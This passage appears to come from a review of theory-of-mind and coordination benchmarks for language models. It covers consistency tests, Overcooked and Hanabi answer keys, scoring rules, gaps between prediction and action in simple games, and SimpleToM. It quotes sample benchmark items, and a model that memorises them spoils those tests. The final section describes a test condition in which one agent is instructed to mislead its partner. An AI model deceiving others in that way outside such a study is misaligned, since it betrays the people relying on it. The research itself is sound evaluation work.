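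Companies have released stronger models since this study, and newer evidence is more mixed. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (October 2026) covers models that play characters rather than predict them. Open-weight models often let a character use information it couldn't have, such as the content of a remark in a language the character didn't understand. Most of them did this even though they could correctly state what the character perceived. Most proprietary models avoided the mistake, but two avoided it in one input format and made it in another. A test writer should therefore vary the format before deciding whether a model can keep track of what somebody knows.

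### The same problem with fruit and with films

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) restated a whole set of problems in a new setting. In the original setting, Jason is standing next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open.

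In the other setting, a character at a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and the character has beliefs about the genres. Each film lasts two hours, so nobody can see both films. The earlier film corresponds to the nearby box and the later one to the distant basket. Every fruit problem has an exact counterpart with films.

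The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents. Jason can't see the actual contents, so they should make no difference, which leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes and the basket contains some he likes, which is true in 4 of the 27. A model that always answered "box" would therefore be right 85% of the time.

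In both settings, GPT-4o's predictions agreed more closely with a rule-based model of human reasoning than with simpler models that ignored beliefs, preferences or effort. The agreement was weaker for films, and its predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. The beliefs it inferred from characters' choices correlated fairly well between settings (0.78), but the preferences it inferred hardly did (0.18). Muchovej and colleagues also found that GPT-4o didn't reliably predict a choice from the beliefs and preferences it had inferred from that same choice.

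GPT-4o could have changed its answer much less than half the time and still had a correlation of 0.48. If it had given a firm answer to every problem and chosen the distant or later option 15% of the time in each setting, this correlation would mean that its answers matched in about 87% of cases. But the mismatches would have been concentrated where beliefs and preferences mattered most. When it sent Jason to the basket, it would have chosen the later film in the matching problem only about 56% of the time.

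The two settings may also not be equivalent. Walking 50 steps takes effort, whereas waiting for a film takes time, and people may weigh these differently. Muchovej and colleagues think this difference probably explains the weaker agreement. Their rule-based model is designed to give matching answers in both settings, but people might not do so.

The study's other main weakness is its age. The researchers ran it in November 2024 on a single model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to perform similarly, but *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In that study, more capable models chose more consistently across settings. But the study tested the models' own decisions rather than their predictions about other people, so it doesn't show that newer models would pass the fruit and film test.

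In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that many apparent failures of theory of mind are failures to track events. They had GPT-4o translate stories into a formal list of events, and a program then worked out the state of the world after each one. When GPT-4o could use this record, its score rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on a benchmark about household activities and from 41.8% to 88.8% on one with several characters. This explanation fits long stories better than the fruit problems, where the prompt states Jason's beliefs outright. The program also recorded what each character had seen and heard, so it did some of the perspective-taking for the model.

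## Writing and scoring the two answer keys

Each scenario needs two answer keys. The partner-action key records what Bob will probably do next, and the best-action key records what Alice should do. Writing the partner-action key requires assuming a policy for Bob. In a case study by Agashe and colleagues, GPT-4 fetches a plate because its partner has an onion and "will probably end up placing it in the cooker". This is a good prediction if Bob wants soup quickly and uses the nearest pot, but not if he always fills the far pot first or is a beginner who hasn't worked out what the pots are for. The best-action key requires the same assumption, since Alice's best response depends on Bob's policy.

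### An empty-handed cook and 13 options

The assumption is often too obvious to notice, but it decides the answer to one of CoordinationQA's sample questions. Alice is holding an onion and standing next to an onion dispenser. Bob is holding nothing and standing next to a pot that has one of the three onions it needs. A second pot, one step from Bob, is empty. Both cooks are right next to s1, one of four shared counters. Agashe and colleagues ask which action Bob intends to take and offer 13 options.

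The distances fit the Counter Circuit layout. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a version of this layout with tomatoes. It describes a ring-shaped kitchen where a central block of counters leaves a corridor one tile wide, so the cooks can't pass each other. The quickest way to get Alice's onion into the pot is for her to put it on the counter at s1, where Bob can pick it up and turn to the pot without taking a step. If he fetches his own onion, he walks 7 steps to the free dispenser and about as many back.

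| Bob's action | When it would be the right prediction |
|---|---|
| Pick up an onion from s1 | He expects Alice to pass hers across, or one is already there |
| Wait | s1 is empty and he expects Alice to put her onion on it |
| Move away | He thinks Alice wants to bring her onion to the pot herself |
| Pick up an onion from the free dispenser | He doesn't count on Alice to pass him anything |
| Pick up a plate from the dispenser | He leaves the onions to Alice and gets ready to serve |
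| Pick up an onion from the dispenser Alice is blocking | He expects her to leave |
| Pick up an onion from another shared counter (3 options) | One is already there |
| Pick up a plate from a shared counter (4 options) | One is already there |

Picking up an onion from s1 and waiting are the strongest answers, and they belong to the same plan. The question is what Bob "intends", which favours the onion. But if s1 is still empty, he can't pick one up yet, so he will wait next.

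Moving away is also defensible. According to the description, Bob is blocking Alice's route to his pot, and in another case study GPT-4 steps aside to let its partner past. Fetching an onion from the free dispenser makes sense for a self-reliant cook. Fetching a plate is harder to defend, because the pot still needs two onions and 20 timesteps of cooking.

The description would normally list what is on each shared counter, as it does in the sample comprehension question, but this one doesn't. The list of options doesn't show what is there either, because it includes both an onion and a plate from each of the four counters, and a counter holds only one object at a time.

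Agashe and colleagues print the question without its answer. The best guess is that they recorded the onion on s1 as correct. If so, a model that answered "wait" would be marked wrong even if it had understood Bob's plan.

Rewording the question would solve part of the problem. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) labels partners' intentions in the onion-soup kitchens with a list of 11 actions, which all involve picking something up, putting something down or delivering a soup. The list doesn't include waiting or moving away. If the question were "What will Bob pick up or put down next?", the answer would be the same whether Bob waits for Alice's onion or takes one already on s1. The method also treats most counters as identical, except those in the middle of the kitchen. This seems a sensible compromise for a multiple-choice test, since it rarely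 matters which ordinary counter Bob uses, but he can only take Alice's onion from the counter where she puts it. Listing the counters' contents and Bob's last few moves would resolve most of the remaining doubt.

The Hanabi sample about which hint to give at the start of a game has a much firmer key. After a hint about rank 1, Bob knows he can play the card. A hint about white would cover his white 4 as well as his white 1. If Bob always plays the leftmost card in a hint, he would still play the white 1, but if he always plays the rightmost, he would play the white 4 and the team would lose a life. The rank hint works as long as Bob knows the rules, so the test writer doesn't need to know which conventions he follows.

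### Where the answers can come from

Agashe and colleagues used annotators' judgement, which is quick, and people have a good sense of what others do in a kitchen. But annotators have to assume a policy for Bob, and they don't usually write it down. Agashe and colleagues filtered out questions they found ambiguous but missed the one about the empty-handed cook. Checking answers within a team may not catch such cases, because people who have spent months on the same game probably share its habits, such as passing onions over the counter. It would be safer to ask outsiders separately and record how many chose each option.

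A second source is recorded human play. If a hundred recorded players had been in Bob's position, the test writer could count how many waited. But pivotal moments are rare, and a particular one may appear in the recordings only once or never. Researchers can instead train a program to imitate the recorded players and check what it does in that position. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built such programs for Hanabi from a large set of human games, because testing with real people is costly and hard to reproduce.

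Imitators can be poor players, though. In Forced Coordination, an agent that imitated human players scored 20.5 or 31 points (about one or one and a half soups) with a human stand-in, depending on where it started. GPT-4-turbo scored 120 or 80 with the same kind of partner. A key copied from an imitator may therefore include a blunder that few people would make. Even a perfect record of human play is a weak source for the best-action key, because the most common choice isn't always the best one.

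With a programmed partner, the writer can run the program to get an exact answer. But this answer key is fair only if the prompt describes the partner's policy or shows enough of its past behaviour to reveal it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners that can't do certain jobs, including one that can't handle plates or deliver dishes. If Bob had that limitation, five of the 13 options would drop out, but the model could rule them out only if the prompt revealed the limitation. If Bob moved at random, the program would still give an exact next action, but even someone with excellent theory of mind couldn't predict it from a description of the kitchen.

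The writer can also let the game continue and use the partner's next action as the key. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does this at every timestep for trained agents. The agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and the researchers infer the predicted action from the change in the partner's position. Position alone can't distinguish a cook who puts an onion in the pot from one who stands still, so this method suits predictions about movement better than those about handling ingredients.

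If the partner is also a language model, researchers can ask it about its beliefs and plans. *ToM2Vec* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model for its partner's next action and current subtask, and for what the partner believes the model is trying to do. It also includes matching prompts for the partner. The partner's answers could serve as the answer key for questions about its beliefs, which its actions may not reveal. They would be less reliable as a key for its next action, because a language model's actions don't always match its stated plans.

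The remaining source is an optimal planner, which searches for the plan that earns the team the most. It is the best source for Alice's action once Bob's policy is fixed. Using it for Bob's action means assuming that Bob is an ideal player, and Carroll and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly with people.

There may also be several ideal plans. *Partner Capability Estimation* points out that many joint plans in Overcooked earn similar returns, so coordination depends on conventions as well as on what each player can do. If the answer key comes from a planner that returns only one of these plans, the others will be marked wrong. Conventions can matter a lot. In Hanabi, the Simplified Action Decoder, an agent that learned by playing with copies of itself, scored 23.7 out of 25 with a copy but only 11.3 and 8.0 with two agents trained by another method. An answer key based on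 its moves would therefore work well only when the partner is a copy.

The most defensible combination is probably to take Bob's policy from a program or from recorded play, give the model evidence of that policy, and have a planner compute Alice's best response to it. (Software can also check that a generated task has a solution, which a later section covers.)

### When Bob is predicting Alice

Bob's next action also depends on whether he is thinking about Alice. Someone who meets another person in a corridor will keep walking if they expect the other to step aside, and will step aside if they don't. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two language-model agents reason about each other to different depths.

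An agent with depth 0 treats its partner as part of the surroundings and makes no prediction about it. An agent with depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, predicts its action and chooses the best response. An agent with depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1, and so on. Agents with depth 1 or 2 answer the same two questions as in the tests, in the same order. They first predict the partner's action, and this prediction is then added to the prompt for choosing their own action.

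The simplest task was a game in which two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if the choices match. In one version, each agent sees only its partner's choice from the previous round. Suppose both have just chosen A.

| Depth | Expects the partner to | Chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No prediction; reacts to the A it has just seen | B |
| 1 | Switch to B | A |
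| 2 | Stay with A | B |

Two agents with depth 0 both switch, match again and keep switching together. Two agents with depth 1 each wait for the other to switch, so neither does. An agent with depth 1 does well with a partner with depth 0 or 2, because exactly one of them switches. In general, agents do best when their depths differ by one.

Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model. They also used two small grids where agents had to get past each other to reach their goals, and a symmetrical version of Cramped Room.

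| Task | Depths differ by one | Other pairings |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, seeing the last round (out of 75 points) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, seeing totals for past rounds (out of 75 points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Second, narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, limit 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

More reasoning about the partner therefore didn't always help. Two agents with depth 2 took almost twice as long to make the soup as an agent with depth 1 paired with one with depth 0. In the A-or-B game, mismatched pairs that saw only the last round scored below the 37.5 points they would have averaged by tossing coins.

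Mu and colleagues then built an agent that works out its partner's depth during the game. It keeps three imaginary partners, one for each depth, and each predicts what the real partner will do. One version of the agent follows whichever imaginary partner has made the fewest mistakes. The other version starts all three at a weight of 1 and multiplies a weight by about 0.37 after each mistake. It then picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If only the depth-1 prediction is wrong in the first round, the probabilities become about 42%, 16% and 42%. The agent still can't distinguish depth 0 from depth 2, but this doesn't matter in the A-or-B game because both call for the same response.

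Both versions worked well with partners of fixed depth, scoring at least 70 of the 75 points in the A-or-B game and finishing the soup in 44 to 58 steps. But when two agents that followed the best record played each other, they scored 0 in the A-or-B game, because both changed their estimates at the same moment. Pairs of the randomising version scored 64 to 68 points, because one of them eventually did something different.

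The researchers chose conditions in which depth was likely to matter. They began every A-or-B game with a failed round and made the kitchen symmetrical, so that neither cook had an obvious job. When they added a third option to the game and made the model's choices more random, mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and the others scored 47 to 74. Random choices would have earned 50. Since the researchers made both changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered more. In Overcooked games with a mix of partners, the adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps, about the same as a conventionally trained agent that had learned by playing with a population of others, which averaged 49.

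Even so, the study shows why a partner-action key has to specify how Bob reasons. In one pair of games, both agents reached the pot area at step 5. The partner with depth 0 tried to move into the same space as the adaptive agent, while the partner with depth 1 predicted the conflict and stayed where it was. Until then, the partners' actions had not revealed their depth. A scenario stopped just before step 5 would therefore have two correct answers to "What will your partner do next?"

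The empty-handed cook presents a similar choice. Bob might go to the free dispenser if he doesn't consider Alice's next move, but he will wait if he predicts that she will pass him her onion. Alice's best action depends on what he does. If he waits, she should put her onion on s1. If he leaves, nobody will be there to pick it up, so she should carry it 6 steps round to the pot he has just left.

### Keys that survive disagreement about Bob

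A test writer doesn't always have to settle what Bob will do. Suppose a pot needs one more onion and Bob may or may not add it. For Alice, fetching a plate is worth 10 points if he adds the onion and 2 if he doesn't. Fetching another onion is worth 4 if he adds his and 7 if he doesn't. If *p* is the probability that he adds it, the expected values are:

- plate: 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*
- onion: 4*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − 3*p*

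The plate is better when 2 + 8*p* is greater than 7 − 3*p*, which means when *p* is above 5/11, or about 45%.

| Probability that Bob adds the onion | Plate | Onion | Alice should fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.40 | 6.10 | Onion |
| 48% | 5.84 | 5.56 | Plate |
| 60% | 6.80 | 5.20 | Plate |
| 95% | 9.60 | 4.15 | Plate |

If one annotator puts the probability at 60% and another at 95%, they disagree a lot about what Bob will do but still agree on Alice's best action, so the best-action key is usable. If their estimates are 30% and 60%, the scenario has no single best action, and the writer should add evidence about Bob or drop the scenario.

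The payoffs are estimates too. If a wasted plate trip is worth 0 rather than 2, the threshold rises to 7/13, or about 54%. A key that assumes *p* is 50% would then change, but one based on a range of 60% to 95% would not.

A robust key can still depend on the partner. In a flipped pair of scenarios, every reasonable estimate of *p* might be above 60% when Bob is holding an onion and below 30% when he is holding a plate. The best action then depends on what Bob is holding, but the annotators don't have to agree on an exact value of *p* in either scenario.

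In the 48% row, Bob is slightly more likely not to add the onion, so the partner-action key is that he doesn't add it. Alice should still fetch the plate, which has the higher expected value because it gains so much when Bob does add his onion. A model that correctly predicted Bob's most likely action but treated that prediction as certain would wrongly have Alice fetch an onion herself. An annotator who writes the two keys one after the other can make the same mistake.

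### Scoring forecasts and near misses

A single prediction doesn't show how confident the model is, so a test can instead ask for a probability and mark it with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really believes. A common example is the Brier score, which meteorologists use for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

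Suppose a model's estimate is that there is a 70% chance Bob will add his onion. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty rises to 0.30 if it reports 100%, and to 0.25 if it reports 50%. A simpler rule, in which the score is the probability the model gave to whatever happened, would reward exaggeration, because reporting 70% would earn 0.58 on average and reporting 100% would earn 0.70.

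With more than two options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. For the empty-handed cook, a model might give 50% to the onion on s1, 25% to waiting, 15% to moving away and 10% to fetching a plate. Its penalty is 0.345 if the answer is the onion and 0.845 if it is waiting. A model that is certain about the onion gets 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. The cautious model does a little worse than the certain one if the obvious answer is right, but much better if the key is one of the other reasonable answers.

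One outcome per scenario gives a noisy score. If Bob is a program that adds the onion 70% of the time, even a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, which is the lowest possible. Researchers can run the program many times, or use the frequencies from recorded human play, and report only the penalty above that minimum. A forecast of 90% has an average penalty of 0.25, so the excess is 0.04.

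Scoring Alice's action by regret gives more information than marking it right or wrong. With the payoffs above and *p* at 48%, fetching the onion is expected to earn 0.28 points less than fetching the plate. At 95%, the same mistake is expected to earn 5.45 points less. Marking both as wrong treats a near-tie and a serious misjudgement as equal, and makes the total depend heavily on how many near-ties the writer included.

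Calculating regret requires a payoff for every option. In Overcooked-AI, a researcher could try each of Alice's options, continue the game with a fixed policy for Bob and a competent one for Alice, and measure how long the team takes to deliver its next soup. This time is a better measure than the score, because the score changes only when somebody delivers a soup. The result depends on how the simulated players behave after the first action, so the researcher should repeat the test with more than one kind of player.

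Regret also handles ties, since two equally good actions both have zero regret. If the test instead marks answers right or wrong, the key should list every action within a small margin of the best. A random guess among 13 options has an 8% chance of being right if one answer is correct and a 23% chance if three are, so the random baseline has to account for the number of correct answers.

The writer of an answer key should look for ties only after establishing what Bob will do. In the A-or-B game, the plan where Alice chooses A and Bob chooses B is worth as much as the reverse. But if Bob is about to choose B, Alice's choosing A earns 5 points and her choosing B earns nothing. A key that credited Alice's part in any ideal team plan would accept both answers, so a model could answer correctly without considering Bob.

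### Scoring the two answers together

Separate totals for predictions and actions don't show how often a model got both right in the same scenario. Suppose a model gets 12 of 18 predictions and 12 of 18 actions right, so it makes 6 mistakes of each kind. It could have both answers right in as few as 6 scenarios, if the mistakes never coincide, or as many as 12, if they always do.

| | Mistakes never coincide | Mistakes are unrelated (on average) | Mistakes always coincide |
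|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Only the prediction right | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the action right | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 2 | 6 |

All three models would score 67% on each question, even though one acts correctly whenever it predicts correctly and another acts correctly in only half of the cases it predicts correctly.

When a model scores near the top of the scale, its separate totals for the two questions nearly fix the number of scenarios in which it got both right. If GPT-4 had got 17 of the 18 right on each question in 2023, it would have got both right in 16 or 17 scenarios. The possible range is much wider for GPT-4-turbo in CoordinationQA. The percentages that Agashe and colleagues report work out at about 36 of the 66 theory-of-mind questions and at most 26 of the 66 planning questions, so it could have got both right in anywhere from 0 to 26 scenarios.

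Giving a mark for each scenario with both answers correct would be a clear improvement, but researchers should publish the counts for all four combinations of right and wrong answers, because each suggests a different problem. A correct prediction with a wrong action may mean that the model misread the distances or ignored its own prediction. A correct action with a wrong prediction may be luck, a crude habit, or a choice that makes sense for many possible Bobs. When both answers are wrong, the model may have chosen the best response to a mistaken prediction. To check this, researchers have to compare its action with the prediction it made.

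## Whether models act on their own predictions

To find out whether a model acts on its predictions, researchers need a game in which they can work out the best response to every prediction. Riemer and colleagues used simple games, such as Rock, Paper, Scissors. They measured how well each model predicted its partner's moves, how well it played, and how well it would have played if it had followed its predictions.

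### The formal definitions

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind with a loss, which is lower when the predictions are better:

L(s, π̂, π, T) = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here s is the starting position, π is the partner's policy, π̂ is the model's approximation of that policy, and T is the number of rounds. The partner's actual moves are a₁ to a_T, and the predicted moves are â₁ to â_T. The function φ converts moves into whatever the test is about, such as a goal or a belief, and D is the distance between the two results. In these experiments, φ leaves the moves as they are and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

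They measure functional theory of mind with regret:

Δ(s, ρ, π, T) = (r*₁ − r₁) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

Here ρ is the model's own policy, r₁ to r_T are the points it earns in each round, and r*₁ to r*_T are the points it would have earned with the best response to this partner. (The measure of how much the partner matters, covered earlier, uses the same Δ.)

The third measurement is the regret of an imaginary player who treats the model's predictions as certain and always plays the best response to them. These four invented rounds, in which the partner always plays Rock and Paper is therefore the best move, show how the three measurements differ.

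| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts | Rock | Rock | Paper | Rock |
| Model plays | Paper | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Regret | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Best response to the prediction | Paper | Paper | Scissors | Paper |
| Regret from playing that | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The model gets one prediction in four wrong, so its literal loss is 25%. Its regret is 3 points, or 0.75 per round. If it had followed its own predictions, its regret would have been 2 points, or 0.5 per round.

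### A hundred rounds against the same move

In the main experiment, each partner picked Rock, Paper or Scissors and played that same move for 100 rounds. The prompt gave the model the payoffs and a record of every round so far. Riemer and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that keeps a table of what each move has earned. The program isn't given the payoffs, so it has to learn them by trying different moves.

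| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret from following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.973 | 0.056 |

Choosing at random would give a regret of 1.0 per round, so Falcon and the basic version of Llama 2 played about as badly as a player who ignored the partner, even though they predicted almost every move correctly. Mixtral did better but still gave up about 54 points in 100 rounds. The table-based learner gave up 8, and Mixtral would have given up only 5 if it had followed its own predictions.

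A model that plays each move a third of the time in Rock, Paper, Scissors misses most of its chances to win against somebody who has played Rock 50 times in a row. Game theory offers one defence of this strategy, which is the game's equilibrium because no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that it makes sense against other AI systems that play optimally. The defence also doesn't apply in the kitchen, where Bob gains nothing by exploiting Alice.

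A more serious doubt is that the model may have made its predictions by continuing a pattern in the text. The researchers gave it the record of the game up to the partner's next move and checked which move it assigned the highest probability. If dozens of lines in the record end with the same move, a model can be right by repeating that move. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral for the next move directly, it predicted far fewer moves correctly.

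| How Mixtral made its choices | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret from following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the record | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Answering a question | 59.6% | 0.881 | 0.606 |
| Reasoning step by step | 33.5% | 0.648 | 0.998 |

When Mixtral answered questions, most of its regret could have come from poor predictions. The gap between prediction and action is therefore large partly because the predictions were measured with the method on which the model performs best. Agents that work with people usually answer questions or follow instructions, so the 59.6% figure may be more relevant.

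The gap was also much smaller in a stronger model, Mistral Large 2, which correctly predicted 91.1% of moves when it answered questions. Its regret was 0.181 per round, and following its predictions would have reduced this only to 0.133.

But Mistral Large 2 did badly in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players get points only if they choose the same option. If both choose J, the model gets 10 points and its partner gets 7. If both choose F, the payoffs are reversed. Against a partner who always chooses the same option, the model only has to choose that option too. Mistral Large 2 predicted 93.5% of the moves but had a regret of 1.955 points per round. If it had followed its predictions, its regret would have been only 0.575.

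### Telling the model its partner's move

If a model chooses badly only because it can't predict its partner, telling it the partner's next move should fix the problem. Riemer and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 70B. They labelled the moves J, F and B so that the model couldn't simply recall that paper beats rock.

| What Llama 3 had to work with | Regret per round |
|---|---|
| Payoffs and past rounds | 0.444 |
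| The same, plus its own prediction | 0.256 or 0.378 |
| The same, plus the partner's actual next move | 0.238 |
| The same, plus an instruction to maximise its points | 0.153 |
| The same, but without the payoffs | 0.103 |
| The same, but with the payoffs and without the past rounds | 1.275 |

(The two figures in the second row come from different ways of getting the prediction.)

A competent player who knows the partner's next move should have no regret. Llama 3 did worse than the table-based learner, even though that learner had to discover both the payoffs and the partner's habits.

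The last two rows suggest why. Without the payoffs, the model could still search the past rounds for an option that had beaten the partner's move. Without the past rounds, it had to work out the winning option from the rules, and it did worse than random guessing. It knew exactly what its partner would do, so it failed at situated reasoning, which means using that knowledge to choose its own action.

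### A model that acts better than it predicts

Riemer and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Qwen model had a regret of 0.074 per round against partners who always played the same move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, about the same as the table-based learner. Yet it correctly predicted only 63.7% of its partners' moves. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.544.

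Riemer and colleagues consider this reversal unique to the reasoning model and suggest that reasoning training may have weakened its ability to predict. But some of their results for ordinary models show the same pattern. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step, it predicted only 39.3% of moves correctly in Rock, Paper, Scissors, little better than chance. Its regret was 0.213, but would have been 0.911 if it had followed its predictions.

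The prompt's wording may partly explain this. In the step-by-step version, a question about which option the other player chose comes before the instruction to "choose the best action". A model that followed this instruction literally would give its own best move instead of a prediction of its partner's move. If the distilled model received the same wording, its score may understate how well it predicted its partner.

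The distilled model may also have played well without predicting anything, by repeating whatever had just earned the most points. Its results against more responsive partners fit this explanation. In Battle of the Sexes, one partner copied the model's last move, so repeating a successful choice kept working, and the model's regret was only 0.045. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, another partner played the move that would have beaten the model's last one, so repeating a winning move would lose the next round. The model's regret there was 0.906, almost as bad as random play.

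It also did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner who copied its last move. Both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays well for one round, but the partner then defects too. (The reported regret of 4.789 per round can't be right if these payoffs are. A player can average about 8 points against this partner and can't average much below 5, so the regret can't be much above 3.)

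### Knowing what somebody knows and predicting what they will do

The games test whether a model uses its prediction to choose an action. Another set of experiments tests an earlier step, whether a model can use what it knows about someone's beliefs to predict what they will do. A model can fail at either step, and results on one don't show whether it can do the other.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions about each story:

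- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Mary can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know about the mould and will pay, which is reasonable. The stories never state what a character sees or believes, so the model has to infer it. The researchers started with 3,600 stories and kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid.

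Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would get 50% right. These are some of the results from the 21 models they tested.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The models consistently judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, shortly after answering that she didn't.

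Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only sometimes. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake inside towards a community garden. GPT-4o had to predict whether her neighbour would offer to help carry the toolbox or keep away and call animal control. It chose animal control after reasoning at length about the danger, without accounting for the fact that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

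Gu and colleagues got better results by reminding the model of the awareness question and its own answer in the prompt before asking about behaviour. GPT-4o's behaviour score rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67.0% to 96.9%. On the judgement question, Claude's score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's only reached 42.2%.

The awareness scores probably overstate what the models understood. Like the stories that Yang and colleagues used, these stories have no flipped versions, so the right answer is always "no" and a model can score well just by favoring that answer. This may be why the smallest model in the study, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 91.8% while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 62.1%.

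#### A follow-up with three open models

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) gave the same questions to three open models. The largest gap was in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 99.4% of the awareness questions right but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Gu and colleagues had found a smaller gap in this model, with scores of 88.1% and 38.5%, so the size of the gap depends on how researchers run the test.

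Saxena and colleagues then tried several ways of helping the model. In one, they reminded it of the character's mental state. In another, they showed it an example question from the same family of scenarios, with its answer. They also trained a small set of added weights on such examples, resetting those weights before each new question.

| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour questions right |
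|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Weight adjustment | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Answered example in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and weight adjustment | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the reminder, which didn't change the model. But help with one question didn't always improve answers to another. The answered example more than doubled the behaviour score, while the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

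The gap also isn't universal. On another benchmark, the difference between scores on questions about characters' attitudes and questions about their beliefs ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. On a third, one model did 7.3 points better on the questions that required it to apply its understanding. These benchmarks use different kinds of questions, so their gaps aren't directly comparable with SimpleToM's.

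#### From a belief to an action

An earlier paper, *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), combined prediction and choice in a single test. It adapted about 500 stories like the Sally-Anne task. In one, Owen sees a suit in a cupboard and leaves, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model has to choose which of them to help by giving him information. It should choose Owen, who will otherwise look for the suit in the cupboard.

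GPT-4 got 93% of the original belief questions right but chose the right person only 50% of the time. On that choice, guessing would have scored 26%, and people scored 90%. These results are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the follow-up tests are still useful.

The researchers gave the models different hints to find out which part of the task was difficult. Clarifying the layout of the room made little difference, but scores rose sharply when the prompt stated that Owen would look for the suit in the cupboard. Unlike Llama 3 in the games, the models could apparently choose the right action once they had the right prediction. However, choosing to help Owen is easier than working out a best response from a payoff table. The hint also mentions Owen and not Nathan, so a model could choose Owen simply because the hint named him.

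### Guiding a partner to the treasure

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Two agents stand in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a treasure. One agent, Marie, knows which box, and the other has to infer it from what she does. They take turns for ten rounds, in which they can move, rotate and change their facial expressions. They also talk in rounds 3, 6 and 9. At the end, the box nearer to the second agent opens.

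Marie should help her partner in some trials and compete in others. Only some of her instructions tell her to consider what her partner believes. This makes four conditions, with 50 trials of each for every model. In three of them, the partner should end up at the treasure. In the fourth, where Marie competes and considers her partner's beliefs, she should mislead her partner into choosing the empty box.

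None of the 11 vision-language models did significantly better than 50% in any condition. Several did significantly worse, partly because a trial also counted as a failure if the partner ended up equally close to both boxes. LLaVA 7B scored 0% in every condition because its agents hardly moved.

PCM-LLM, a comparison system, combines a language model with a hand-designed module that represents what each agent believes and uses this to choose actions. It scored between 84% and 92% in the three conditions that should lead to the treasure, and 70% when Marie had to mislead her partner. These results show that the task is possible, but not that other models need such a module.

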